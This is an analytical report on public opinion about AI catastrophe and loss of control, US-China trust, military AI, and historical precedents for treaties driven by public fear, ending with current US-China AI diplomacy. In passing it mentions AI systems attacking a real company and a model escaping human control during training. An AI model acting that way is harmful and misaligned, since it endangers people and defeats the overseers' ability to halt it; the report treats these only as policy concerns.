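Americans and Chinese have little trust in each other's governments. In Li's parallel surveys, people trusted their own government most on AI and the rival government least, with the European Union, technology firms and research institutes in between. Chinese respondents may have overstated their trust in Beijing out of political caution, but the order was the same in the United States.

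People who supported international cooperation and people who thought AI was good for society both reported more trust in a broad set of actors, including the rival government. Li suggests that stressing shared benefits and collaboration might therefore narrow the trust gap. This is a problem for a treaty motivated by shared fear, because the people most worried about AI may be the least willing to trust the rival government.

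Pew Research Center's 2025 survey found that, in many countries, people who were mainly excited about AI were generally more likely than those who were mainly concerned to trust the US, China and the EU, as well as their own country, to regulate it. In Brazil, for example, 58% of the excited group trusted the US, compared with 30% of the concerned group. This doesn't prove that fear reduces trust, because some people may take a favourable view of most things, including AI and foreign governments.

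### Whom do other countries trust?

Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted each of four actors to regulate AI effectively. A median of 55% had at least some trust in their own country, 53% in the EU, 37% in the US and 27% in China. The table gives the figures for ten of the countries.

| Country | Trust own country | Trust the EU | Trust the US | Trust China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
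| United States | 44% | 43% | 44% | 13% |
| United Kingdom | 57% | 56% | 37% | 24% |
| Germany | 70% | 71% | 33% | 23% |
| France | 47% | 47% | 21% | 17% |
| Japan | 41% | 43% | 41% | 7% |
| South Korea | 55% | 53% | 58% | 21% |
| India | 89% | 44% | 64% | 27% |
| Indonesia | 74% | 58% | 54% | 64% |
| Nigeria | 46% | 72% | 79% | 79% |
| Brazil | 36% | 26% | 35% | 32% |

People in the rich democracies strongly distrusted China, but Nigerians trusted China and the US equally, and Indonesians trusted China more than the US. Brazilians didn't trust any of the four very much.

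Americans were about as likely to trust the EU as their own government, and more than three times as likely to trust the EU as to trust China. Li's Chinese respondents also trusted the EU more than they trusted the US government. Both publics might therefore accept European or other outside inspectors more readily than inspectors from each other's countries. This is a guess based on questions about regulation in general, since neither survey included questions about inspectors.

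The figures for the US may already be out of date. In July 2026, Associated Press' *China and Xi are seen more favorably than the US and Trump* (2026) reported that people in many countries had come to view China more favourably than the US, after years of preferring the US. Pew's respondents were more likely to trust a country on AI if they viewed it favourably overall, so trust in American regulation has probably fallen too. Pew's next survey covered 37 countries, and The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) lists Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka among those where people trust China more on AI regulation. None of these four was in the 2025 survey, so the results don't show that opinion there has changed.

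Americans also have doubts about their own government, which would have to enforce any limits on American companies. Stanford HAI reports that 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with an international average of 54%. Pew's figure for Americans was well above Stanford HAI's, at 44%. In Pew's survey, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the government on this, so the national figure may depend partly on who is in power.

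### Seeing China ahead

Public First's June 2026 poll suggests that people can think a country is ahead in AI without trusting its models. Chen reports that people in 11 of 15 countries thought China was ahead of the US. But Public First's net trust score, the share of people who trusted a country's models minus the share who distrusted them, was +22 for Japan, +16 for the US and −8 for China.

The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that a "clear majority" in each of the 11 countries believe China leads. That may be too strong, since Chen gives the share in Canada, Britain and France only as "at least 40 per cent". People trusted models from their own country most, and Chinese models attracted both strong trust and strong distrust. Because the question was about models, the answers may reflect people's willingness to give a Chinese chatbot their data more than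 their views on whether Beijing would honour a treaty.

American views on who is ahead in AI are unclear. In Public First's poll, 51% of Americans thought the US was ahead and 24% thought China was. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey from later that month, 12% thought the US was more advanced and 36% thought China was, while 18% called the two equal and 33% were not sure. These extra options can't fully explain the difference, because among people who named a leader, Public First's respondents chose the US by two to one and Pew's chose China by three to one. A larger share of AI users in Public First's online sample wouldn't fully explain it either, since Pew's chatbot users also put China ahead, by 36% to 16%.

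The disagreement over which country is ahead matters because a pause would keep the countries in their current positions. Americans who think the US is ahead might accept that, while those who think it is behind might want to catch up first. But people who expect China to pull further ahead might welcome a pause because it would prevent that.

### Leadership and shared oversight

Americans want their country to lead in AI, but many would also share control of it, as the RAND survey showed. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that, when asked how concerned they would be if China led the world in AI, 38% answered 10 out of 10 and 72% answered at least 6.

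Support for safety monitoring was just as strong. In the same survey by Sargent and colleagues, 78% rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems at 6 or higher, and 48% rated it at 10. Many people must therefore both want AI monitored and worry about China.

People's choice between American and multinational control was tied more closely to their concern about China than to their support for monitoring. The regression by Sargent and colleagues implies that, with other answers held constant, people who rated monitoring highest had about 2.4 times the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over the US government as people who rated it lowest. It also implies that people most concerned about China had about five times the odds of choosing the US government over a partnership as people least concerned. Both estimates are rough because they compare the two ends of the scale.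 Still, they suggest that a politician who stressed the Chinese threat could undo much of the support for shared oversight that a safety warning had created.

How strongly Americans say they want the US to lead in AI depends on how they are asked. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* describes a Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project in which 79% thought it important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries. When Pew Research Center offered several degrees of importance, 43% thought it extremely or very important for the US to lead, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not very or not at all important.

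The youngest American adults cared least about leading in AI. Only 26% of those under 30 called it extremely or very important, compared with 56% of those 65 and over. In YouGov's 2025 survey, adults under 30 were also more likely than the oldest group to name AI as a likely cause of extinction.

When Gallup asked how the US should develop AI, 42% wanted to work with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19% with a few close allies and 14% alone. These answers show support for cooperating with friendly countries, but a pause on the most powerful systems would need China to take part. Some people might favour a broad coalition because they want help competing with China.

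*AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (January 2019) reports that Americans weakly agreed with both investing more in military AI and working hard to cooperate with China to avoid an arms race, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, so a person's view on one barely predicted their view on the other.

### Fear of AI and support for military AI

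*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) found that people who saw more risk in AI were less reluctant to let armies use it. The researchers had predicted the opposite before they collected their data. In January 2026 they surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine places: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, ranging from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

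With other attitudes held constant, each extra point of perceived AI risk on a seven-point scale was associated with 0.10 points more support for military AI, also on a seven-point scale. Someone at the top of the risk scale would therefore be about 0.6 points more supportive than someone at the bottom. This association was fairly consistent across the nine countries. Support was more strongly associated with perceived benefits (0.45 per point) and hawkish views on the use of force (0.17 per point).

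Jungherr and colleagues offer two explanations. People who think AI is powerful and dangerous may expect other countries to arm themselves with it and think their own country must do the same. This is a security dilemma, in which each side's attempt to protect itself makes the other less safe. Alternatively, a high risk score may just mean that someone considers AI important, with both good and bad effects. The survey results can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

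Answering style may be part of the explanation too. People with more confidence in the international order were also more supportive of military AI, again contrary to the researchers' prediction. We would expect this pattern if some people gave high ratings to everything. Holding the other attitudes constant removes some of the effect of answering style, but perhaps not all of it.

The risk scale also averages answers about existential threats to humanity with answers about job losses, parties manipulating voters and loss of control over people's lives. People who fear extinction might feel differently about military AI from people who fear unemployment.

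These weaknesses leave the security-dilemma explanation unproven, but the result still counts against the argument that shared fear will produce support for joint rules. Frightened people can still support arming, and the publics of two rival countries might each tell their government to build faster. A government that wanted public fear to support a treaty would have to persuade people that its own AI was dangerous, as well as its rival's.

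People can support military AI and still accept limits on it. A fully autonomous system that kills was the least popular of the six uses in every country. Its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89 out of 7, so people elsewhere were reluctant more than opposed. Even so, people in rival countries ranked the same use last, which could help negotiators who wanted to keep humans in charge of lethal force.

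### Limits without China

In several American polls, respondents weighed safety against speed. Vigers and Lall report that 80% of respondents in the Gallup survey wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop it as quickly as possible. That question didn't mention rival countries, but one in a Fox News poll did. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that about eight in ten registered voters in that poll favoured a careful approach to manage risks, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.

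*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a Change Research poll that asked more explicitly about losing the lead to China. In April 2026, a majority of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead in AI. Even with that condition, more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. A year earlier, a majority had also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress. Voters want both safety and the lead, but most choose safety when asked to pick one.

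People would have to accept more under a pause than under "stricter rules," which might slow companies only slightly. They may also doubt that such rules would make the US lose its lead. The Future of Life Institute found that just under two-thirds of Americans support an immediate pause until AI is proven safe, but the question included no condition about rivals. In Public First's poll for Politico, Trump's voters were fairly evenly divided on a pause, and many were willing to take extra risks to keep up with other countries.

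Mentioning China can change some minds. In a poll by America's New Majority Project, 33% of Americans preferred policies to develop AI as quickly as possible after considering the threat of China leading the world in AI. The project calls this a "14% increase" over their first answers to the same question, which probably means a rise of 14 percentage points, from 19%. Asking the same people twice may exaggerate the effect, since some will guess that the new information is supposed to change their answer. Even after considering China, about two-thirds did not choose the fastest development.

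The same poll found that 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI, including 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats. Naming the party instead of the country may have increased distrust, but Americans also had little trust in "China" in Pew's survey. The poll measured how many people distrust the party, not how likely each of them thinks cheating is, so the 74% can't be used directly in the simple game above. In that game, a country that thought its rival 74% likely to cheat would race. People who expect cheating may also prefer an agreement with inspections to no agreement.

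Most campaigners for a pause don't want the US to stop alone. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes the activist group PauseAI as asking primarily for an international pause under a treaty that China would also have to sign. Polls about falling behind China therefore test support for a less appealing proposal than the one campaigners are making. If most voters accept stricter rules even when that means falling behind China, more might accept limits that also bound China. But Fathom found that Americans' support for international coordination dropped once they learned that the US would cede control.

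Chinese opinion could be a problem for a different reason. Among the elite students Corvino and Li surveyed, more opposed a worldwide pause than supported one. A worldwide pause would stop American companies too, so fear of falling behind probably doesn't explain most of the opposition, unless the students expected the Americans to cheat. Many may have seen no need to stop, in which case inspections would do little to change their minds.

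To separate these reasons, researchers could randomly assign people in the US, China and Europe to one of four versions of a question about pausing. The first would ask about their country pausing alone, without mentioning rivals. The others would ask about it pausing while rivals carried on, pausing together with rivals, or pausing together under inspections that could detect cheating. With 1,000 people per version in each country, the margin of error on a difference between two versions would be about 4 percentage points. If support rose when rivals joined, fear of falling behind would explain some of the reluctance to pause. If it rose again with inspections, negotiators could hope to overcome some of the distrust without first improving how the rival publics see each other.

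## Has shared public fear produced international agreements before?

Public fear has contributed to a few international agreements, mostly when powerful governments had their own reasons to agree. Fear of radioactive fallout helped bring about the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests. Polls have found widespread opposition to autonomous weapons for years, but governments still have no binding treaty on them. Large majorities also want more action on climate change, yet the main climate agreement lets each country choose its own target.

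### A deal has to pass twice

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes many international negotiations as a two-level game. A government bargains with other governments abroad and with parties, interest groups and voters at home, and it needs a deal that both sides will accept. A country's win-set is the set of deals that would pass at home, and two countries can agree only if their win-sets overlap. British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements before the Falklands War, but domestic politics blocked them all.

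Suppose two countries are negotiating how strictly to limit powerful AI, on a scale from 0 (no limit) to 10 (a complete stop). Country A's politics would allow anything from 2 to 5, and Country B's anything from 4 to 8, so they could agree on a limit between 4 and 5. If A's public becomes more afraid and will accept limits up to 7, the range of possible deals grows to between 4 and 7. But frightened people may reject weak deals. If A's public refuses anything below 6, the range shrinks to between 6 and 7. Distrust can rule out every deal, for example if A's public insists on inspections that B's army will never allow.

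Putnam's main example, the 1978 Bonn summit, has little to do with mass opinion. West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy, Japan promised to pursue faster growth and the United States promised to stop holding down domestic oil prices. Putnam found that the deal was possible only because a powerful minority within each government already wanted what the other countries were demanding. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, "let himself be pushed" into a policy he privately favoured. This suggests that public fear of AI may help most where some officials already want an agreement and need an argument to use against their colleagues.

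Voters also trust some leaders more than others to make concessions. A hawk like Richard Nixon could open relations with China without looking weak, while a dove would have faced more suspicion. *The ratification premium* argues that dovish presidents can get around this suspicion by making deals with other elites or designing policies that make them less accountable to voters, both of which reduce the influence of public opinion.

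### Why salience matters more than approval

Politicians have little reason to follow a majority that won't act on its opinion. Suppose 70% of voters favour a limit on AI and 15% oppose it, but only 2% of supporters would change their vote over the issue, compared with 20% of opponents. A candidate who backs the limit gains at most 1.4% of the electorate and risks losing 3%. Opposing the limit is then safer even though most voters favour it, and a poll that measures only approval would not show this.

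*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that elites and institutions mostly determine policy when an issue has low salience. It also draws on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of France, Germany, Poland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. The American voters who thought extinction likely but didn't name AI among their top issues fit the same pattern.

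When an issue becomes prominent, however, parties may take opposite sides on it, and American liberals and conservatives have already diverged in how much they fear AI ending humanity. A formal treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of US senators, which nearly always requires support from both parties. Presidents can avoid that vote by making a less formal agreement, but their successors can then leave it easily. Barack Obama joined the Paris Agreement on climate change this way, and Donald Trump has withdrawn from it twice.

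### What opinion can do in China

Chinese leaders don't need voters to approve a treaty, but they watch the public mood because unrest could threaten their rule. In January 2013, extreme smog in Beijing caused widespread anger, and that September the government announced a national plan to clean the air. In late 2022, it dropped most of its Covid restrictions shortly after protests against lockdowns. Public anger was only one influence in each case. Smog was also damaging people's health, and the Covid restrictions were expensive and no longer containing the virus. People were also living with these problems every day, which isn't true of a possible future loss of control over AI.

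Public opinion can also make compromise harder. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss has argued that Beijing sometimes allows nationalist protests to convince foreign governments that backing down would be too risky for it. A Chinese negotiator could use public preference for national AI rules in the same way, although that preference was mild in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment. The Chinese government also influences public opinion through censorship and state media, so it could probably build support for an agreement it wanted, and the public seems more likely to permit a treaty than to demand one.

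### Autonomous weapons

Lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, are a useful precedent because the technology is closely related and Ipsos has polled people about them repeatedly. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) reports that, on average across 28 countries, 61% of adults opposed using them in war, 21% supported it and 17% had no opinion. Opponents outnumbered supporters in every country except India, where 56% were in favour. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019) reports that opposition averaged 61% in 2018, up from 56% in 2017.

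The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups that commissioned the survey, stresses that majorities were opposed even in five of the countries most active in developing such weapons. Opposition was 58% in Russia, 56% in the United Kingdom, 55% in the United States and 53% in both China and Israel. The results in China and Israel are too close to half to be clear majorities, because Ipsos puts the uncertainty at 3.5 points for samples the size of China's and 5 points for Israel's. The samples in China, Russia, Israel and India were also more urban, educated or affluent than the general population.

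Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) notes that all 28 countries surveyed had taken part in diplomatic talks on autonomous weapons since 2014. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. In November 2026, the members met in Geneva and again failed to start negotiating binding rules. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they gave a group of experts until 2028 to draft an instrument and postponed deciding whether it would be binding. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

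The main obstacle was a rule requiring consensus. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that any single country can block an agreement. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents of binding rules. In all three countries, more people had opposed the weapons than supported them.

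Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text became weaker. At about two o'clock on the final morning, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions had gone. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind, and delegates murmured that Russia was playing a two-level game. (Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for binding rules.)

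If the delegates were right, Russia was using a tactic that Putnam's theory predicts. A negotiator who is constrained at home can demand more from the other countries. But the constraint came from the Russian government, while 58% of Russians in the Ipsos poll opposed the weapons. Public opinion doesn't affect this kind of negotiation if the government doesn't need public approval.

The case of autonomous weapons is strong evidence that broad disapproval isn't enough to produce a treaty, but it doesn't show that public pressure can't work. Ipsos asked whether people opposed using the weapons, not whether they wanted a treaty or how much they cared. Opinion may also have changed since 2020. When Jungherr and colleagues asked about a fully autonomous lethal system in January 2026, the average answer was negative only in Britain. Wars in Ukraine and elsewhere have given armies practical reasons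 to want these weapons, and may have made some voters more tolerant of them.

Countries that want a ban could negotiate a separate treaty outside the consensus process. Most of the world's governments agreed to ban landmines this way in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Such a treaty can still discourage the use of a weapon, but a treaty on loss of control of AI without the United States and China would not cover most of the companies building the most powerful systems.

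### Nuclear tests and the freeze

Nuclear testing is a better example of public fear having influence. In 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test spread fallout over inhabited Pacific islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Scientists later found strontium-90, a radioactive substance produced by the tests, in milk and children's teeth. Protests grew in several countries. In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

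American opinion did not consistently favour a test ban. In mid-1961, while both superpowers were observing an informal halt to testing, Gallup found that Americans favoured resuming tests by about two to one. By September 1963, about 80% approved of the test ban treaty, but by then President John F. Kennedy's government had signed it and he had campaigned for it, so some of that support resulted from the agreement itself. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also shown both governments how close they could come to nuclear war.

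The treaty allowed underground tests, partly because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. Kennedy also promised military leaders a vigorous programme of underground testing because he needed their support. The superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The treaty ended most of the fallout that had frightened people, and public concern about nuclear weapons faded while the arms race continued. Public concern about AI could fade in the same way if an agreement removed the harms people notice but didn't restrict the development of more dangerous systems.

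Public pressure returned in the early 1980s, when American campaigners called on both superpowers to freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. Polls usually found that about 70% or more of Americans supported the idea. In June 1982, up to a million people rallied for disarmament in New York, and that November Californians voted narrowly for a freeze. President Ronald Reagan opposed it and still won 49 of the 50 states in 1984. Many freeze supporters evidently voted for him because other issues mattered more to them.

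The superpowers never adopted the freeze, but in 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to eliminate a class of land-based missiles, with inspectors on each other's territory. The movement may have helped by making arms control politically attractive to Reagan. He also disliked nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev wanted to spend less on the arms race. These causes are hard to separate, but a treaty seems unlikely without Gorbachev, whatever the American public thought.

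More recent opinion on nuclear weapons has had less effect. In the August 2024 poll for The Elders, 69% of people across five countries supported total nuclear disarmament. Support was 62% in the United States and 66% in India, which both have nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed country has joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

### The pandemic agreement

The World Health Organization's members adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after more than three years of negotiations. In committee, 124 countries voted for it, none voted against and 11 abstained. The Elders' poll had found 77% support for such a treaty the year before. But the poll came late in the negotiations, so it can't show that public demand started them. Governments also had their own reasons to prepare for another pandemic, since they had just been through one that killed millions of people and damaged their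 economies.

Even that experience produced only a modest agreement. It gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns or vaccine mandates, and negotiators left the hardest dispute, over sharing virus samples and the vaccines made from them, to a later annex. Countries couldn't sign the agreement until they had settled the annex, and 60 had to ratify the agreement for it to take effect. The United States, one of the five countries in The Elders' poll, had announced its withdrawal from the WHO and took no part in the final negotiations.

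The poll also found that 68% thought the lessons of Covid had prepared the world for future pandemics, so some treaty supporters may have felt little urgency about it. The larger difficulty for AI is that the pandemic agreement came after a pandemic. Governments can learn from one pandemic and prepare for the next, but they might not get a second chance after permanently losing control of AI.

### Climate change and what people think others want

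Polling on climate change shows how much support can depend on the cost. In 2021 and 2022, the Gallup World Poll interviewed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries, by telephone or face to face, using probability samples. Worldwide, 89% wanted their government to do more about global warming, and 86% thought people in their country should try to fight it. Fewer people, 69%, were willing to contribute 1% of their household income every month.

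Countries also differed much more when the question involved money. The share willing to contribute 1% ranged from 30% to 93% across countries, while in more than half of them over 90% wanted more government action. Willingness to pay was lower in richer countries, averaging 62% in the richest fifth and 78% in the poorest fifth. The questions without a cost made publics look more alike than they were. Surveys on AI catastrophe have the same weakness, because they rarely measure what people would give up.

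Governments have responded to this support only partly. The Paris Agreement of 2015 covers nearly every country, but each sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. Global emissions were higher in 2024 than in 2015. Countries where more people thought their fellow citizens should act had passed more climate laws, but the correlation was only 0.20, so this measure of opinion accounts for about 4% of the variation in the number of laws. Wealth, dependence on fossil fuels and the influence of energy companies probably matter too.

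People also underestimated how many others in their country would contribute 1% of their income. The average guess was 43%, but 69% were willing, and the average guess was too low in all 125 countries. Psychologists call this kind of misjudgment pluralistic ignorance. In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) found that 80% to 90% of 6,119 Americans underestimated how many others supported major climate policies or were concerned about climate change.

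These mistakes could discourage cooperation, because many people are willing to contribute only if others do. In the 125-country survey, each additional percentage point in a person's estimate of how many others would contribute was associated with a 0.46-point increase in the probability that they would contribute themselves. If the estimate caused the willingness, correcting the 26-point error would raise willingness by about 12 points. The real effect could be much smaller, since people who are willing to pay may assume that others are like them.

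There is little data on this gap for AI. Americans in Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll *over*estimated how many others thought extinction from AI within ten years was at least moderately likely. This may be because people generally guess too high when the true figure is very low. That can't explain the climate result, where the average guess was on the wrong side of 50%. *I see a double-edged sword* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,004 Americans about ChatGPT, but it appears to have studied how people think ChatGPT affects others, rather than what they think others want.

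There seems to be no published survey of people's guesses about how many of their fellow citizens, or how many people in a rival country, would accept limits on AI. Guesses about the rival country may matter more for a treaty, because an American who thinks nobody in China worries about AI has one more reason to expect China to break a pause. Publishing the actual levels of support would help only if people's guesses were too low, and some Americans might find Chinese support for a pause lower than they had hoped.

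### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In 2012, the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg published an experiment on whether fear of a catastrophe makes people cooperate. Groups of students played a game in which each player could keep money or contribute it to a common effort. If the group's contributions fell short of a threshold, every player suffered a large loss. Before deciding what to give, players could propose a group target and pledge an amount, but nobody had to keep a pledge.

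When players knew the threshold, most groups contributed enough to avoid the catastrophe. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. But when players knew only that the threshold lay within a range, cooperation collapsed and most groups failed to avoid the catastrophe.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Ten players each stand to lose €20 unless the group contributes €150. If the group is on course to reach exactly €150, a player who holds back €1 loses €20, so everyone has a strong reason to pay. If the threshold could instead be anywhere between €100 and €200, with every amount equally likely, holding back €1 raises the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which costs that player an average of 20 cents. Each player is then better off keeping the euro, even though contributing it would save the group €2 on average.

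AI is closer to the second version, although the students knew that a threshold existed and roughly where it was. Nobody knows how capable an AI system would have to be before people lost control of it, and experts disagree about whether that will happen at all. Two governments could therefore both fear a catastrophe and still each conclude that one more advance probably wouldn't cause it.

The comparison is less discouraging in two respects. First, human extinction would be a far larger loss relative to what countries would give up by showing restraint. In the example, contributing would be worthwhile even with an uncertain threshold if each player stood to lose more than €100 instead of €20. But leaders who think the chance of catastrophe is tiny will heavily discount the loss from extinction. Second, AI has fewer main players. If two players shared the same total loss of €200, each would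 stand to lose €100 and would break even on an extra €1 contributed. Negotiators could also agree on a limit visible to all and treat it as the threshold, but each country would still be tempted to exceed it unless the others could detect this and respond.

### Do warnings of extinction mobilise people?

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. To find out what would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative, they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about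 existential risk did worst.

Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at online searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the extinction statement and the Bletchley Park summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when news stories linked chatbots to suicides. The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives.

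The message test is weaker evidence than it looks, because when people have to rank messages, one must come last even if all of them would have persuaded those people. The researchers also didn't measure whether anyone signed a petition. In their focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected this to political action, because many thought it was up to them to retrain. That undermines the case for a jobs campaign, which might also lead to demands for retraining or unemployment benefits that a government can provide without a treaty. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest success, particularly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents, and they are closer to what an international agreement would cover.

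The events of autumn 2026 are the best evidence against the argument that most people can't engage with the idea of extinction. Jacob Coxon's resignation post was explicitly about AI killing everyone, and it reached far more people than almost any earlier warning. That September, majorities in all six countries in Public First's poll saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

But reading a post or answering a poll takes little effort, and there is still no good measure of how many people contacted a politician or changed their vote because of the warnings. The surge may also fit a milder version of the argument. Coxon was an insider who had given up his job, whereas the messages in the 2025 test were not attributed to anyone. By September 2026, AI systems had also attacked a real company, and extinction warnings may work better when people can connect them to something that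 has already happened. Trippenbach and colleagues similarly explain the success of *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war. Viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the Second World War.

Public attention would also have to last long enough to produce a treaty. In Germany, fear of extinction was still widespread two months after Coxon's post, but nine years passed between the 1954 hydrogen bomb test and the test ban. Pollsters could track attention by regularly asking people in several countries which issues matter most to their vote, without mentioning AI.

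## What could governments agree on now?

As of December 2026, governments look closest to agreeing on independent safety testing, reporting of serious incidents and some form of human control over AI, which would require little sacrifice from most of them. They could adopt all of these measures without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is or what AI is for. Limits on dangerous development would be much harder to agree on, because countries that hope AI will make them richer would want something in return.

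### Agreement without shared reasons

People can support the same law protecting an endangered species for different reasons. One may feel a duty to nature, another may want to keep an ecosystem stable, and a third may think the species might yield a medicine. *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994) calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people accept a result and a modest reason for it but leave their deeper disagreements unsettled. Judges constantly reach such agreements because they have to decide many cases quickly alongside colleagues who don't share their values.

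Sunstein (1995) observes in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that when judges and lawyers disagree about an abstraction, they become more specific. Diplomats often do the opposite and agree on a principle vague enough for everyone to sign. That can also be useful, as when Eastern European countries adopted constitutions full of abstract provisions after communism, but it leaves the dispute to whoever applies the words later.

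Stix and Maas (2021) brought the idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap*. They wrote about two groups of researchers, one worried about present harms such as biased algorithms and the other about far more advanced AI. Both groups could, for example, support the same rules on military AI for different reasons. Stix and Maas think this approach suits urgent problems where the underlying disagreement is unlikely to be settled soon. Governments' disagreements about catastrophic risk seem to fit, although some leaders would deny the urgency, and rival states have more to lose from a bad agreement than rival scholars do.

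Governments could agree that humans must be able to stop an AI system without accepting each other's reasons for it. One government might fear extinction, another might fear losing political control at home, a third might want to be able to recall faulty products, and a fourth might have generals who don't want weapons that ignore orders. All four could accept a rule that developers must show inspectors, once a year, that they can halt every running copy of their most powerful models within ten minutes.

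The governments' different reasons for accepting the rule would matter again when a case arose that it didn't cover. If a company asked to exempt models still in training, the government concerned with faulty products might agree, since no customer uses them yet. The government that feared extinction would refuse, because a system might first escape control during training. The government worried about its own power might insist that the state hold the switch instead of the company. Stix and Maas warn that such agreements can be brittle for this reason, and regard them as a stopgap. Negotiators could reduce the problem by settling foreseeable cases in the text of the agreement.

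Stix and Maas also warn against settling on a principle such as "responsible AI development", which commits nobody to any particular action. The principle "Humans must remain in control of AI" has much the same problem unless it comes with a test that a developer could fail.

### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China have already reached one agreement without sharing reasons. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Donald Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, says that it must develop under human control. In September they nevertheless agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"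 dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that the White House expected a regular dialogue to begin by November. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, both leaders wanted humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Bessent also spoke of "major" military operations, so it is unclear whether a single drone strike would count. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, mentions no military agreement, only Xi's call for the two countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails"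 for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi also discussed superintelligence, but not how to define it. The two governments therefore share a general commitment to human control but have not yet agreed on a specific rule.

At home, the American government relies on promises from companies. Six of them accepted internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards under the White House Accord of 29 September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord is voluntary, though the White House was considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

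The US government has opposed new international institutions to oversee AI. Four weeks before the Accord, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that American officials would press the G20, a group of major economies that includes China and India, not to create any. The Accord covers only companies, so it did not change this position.

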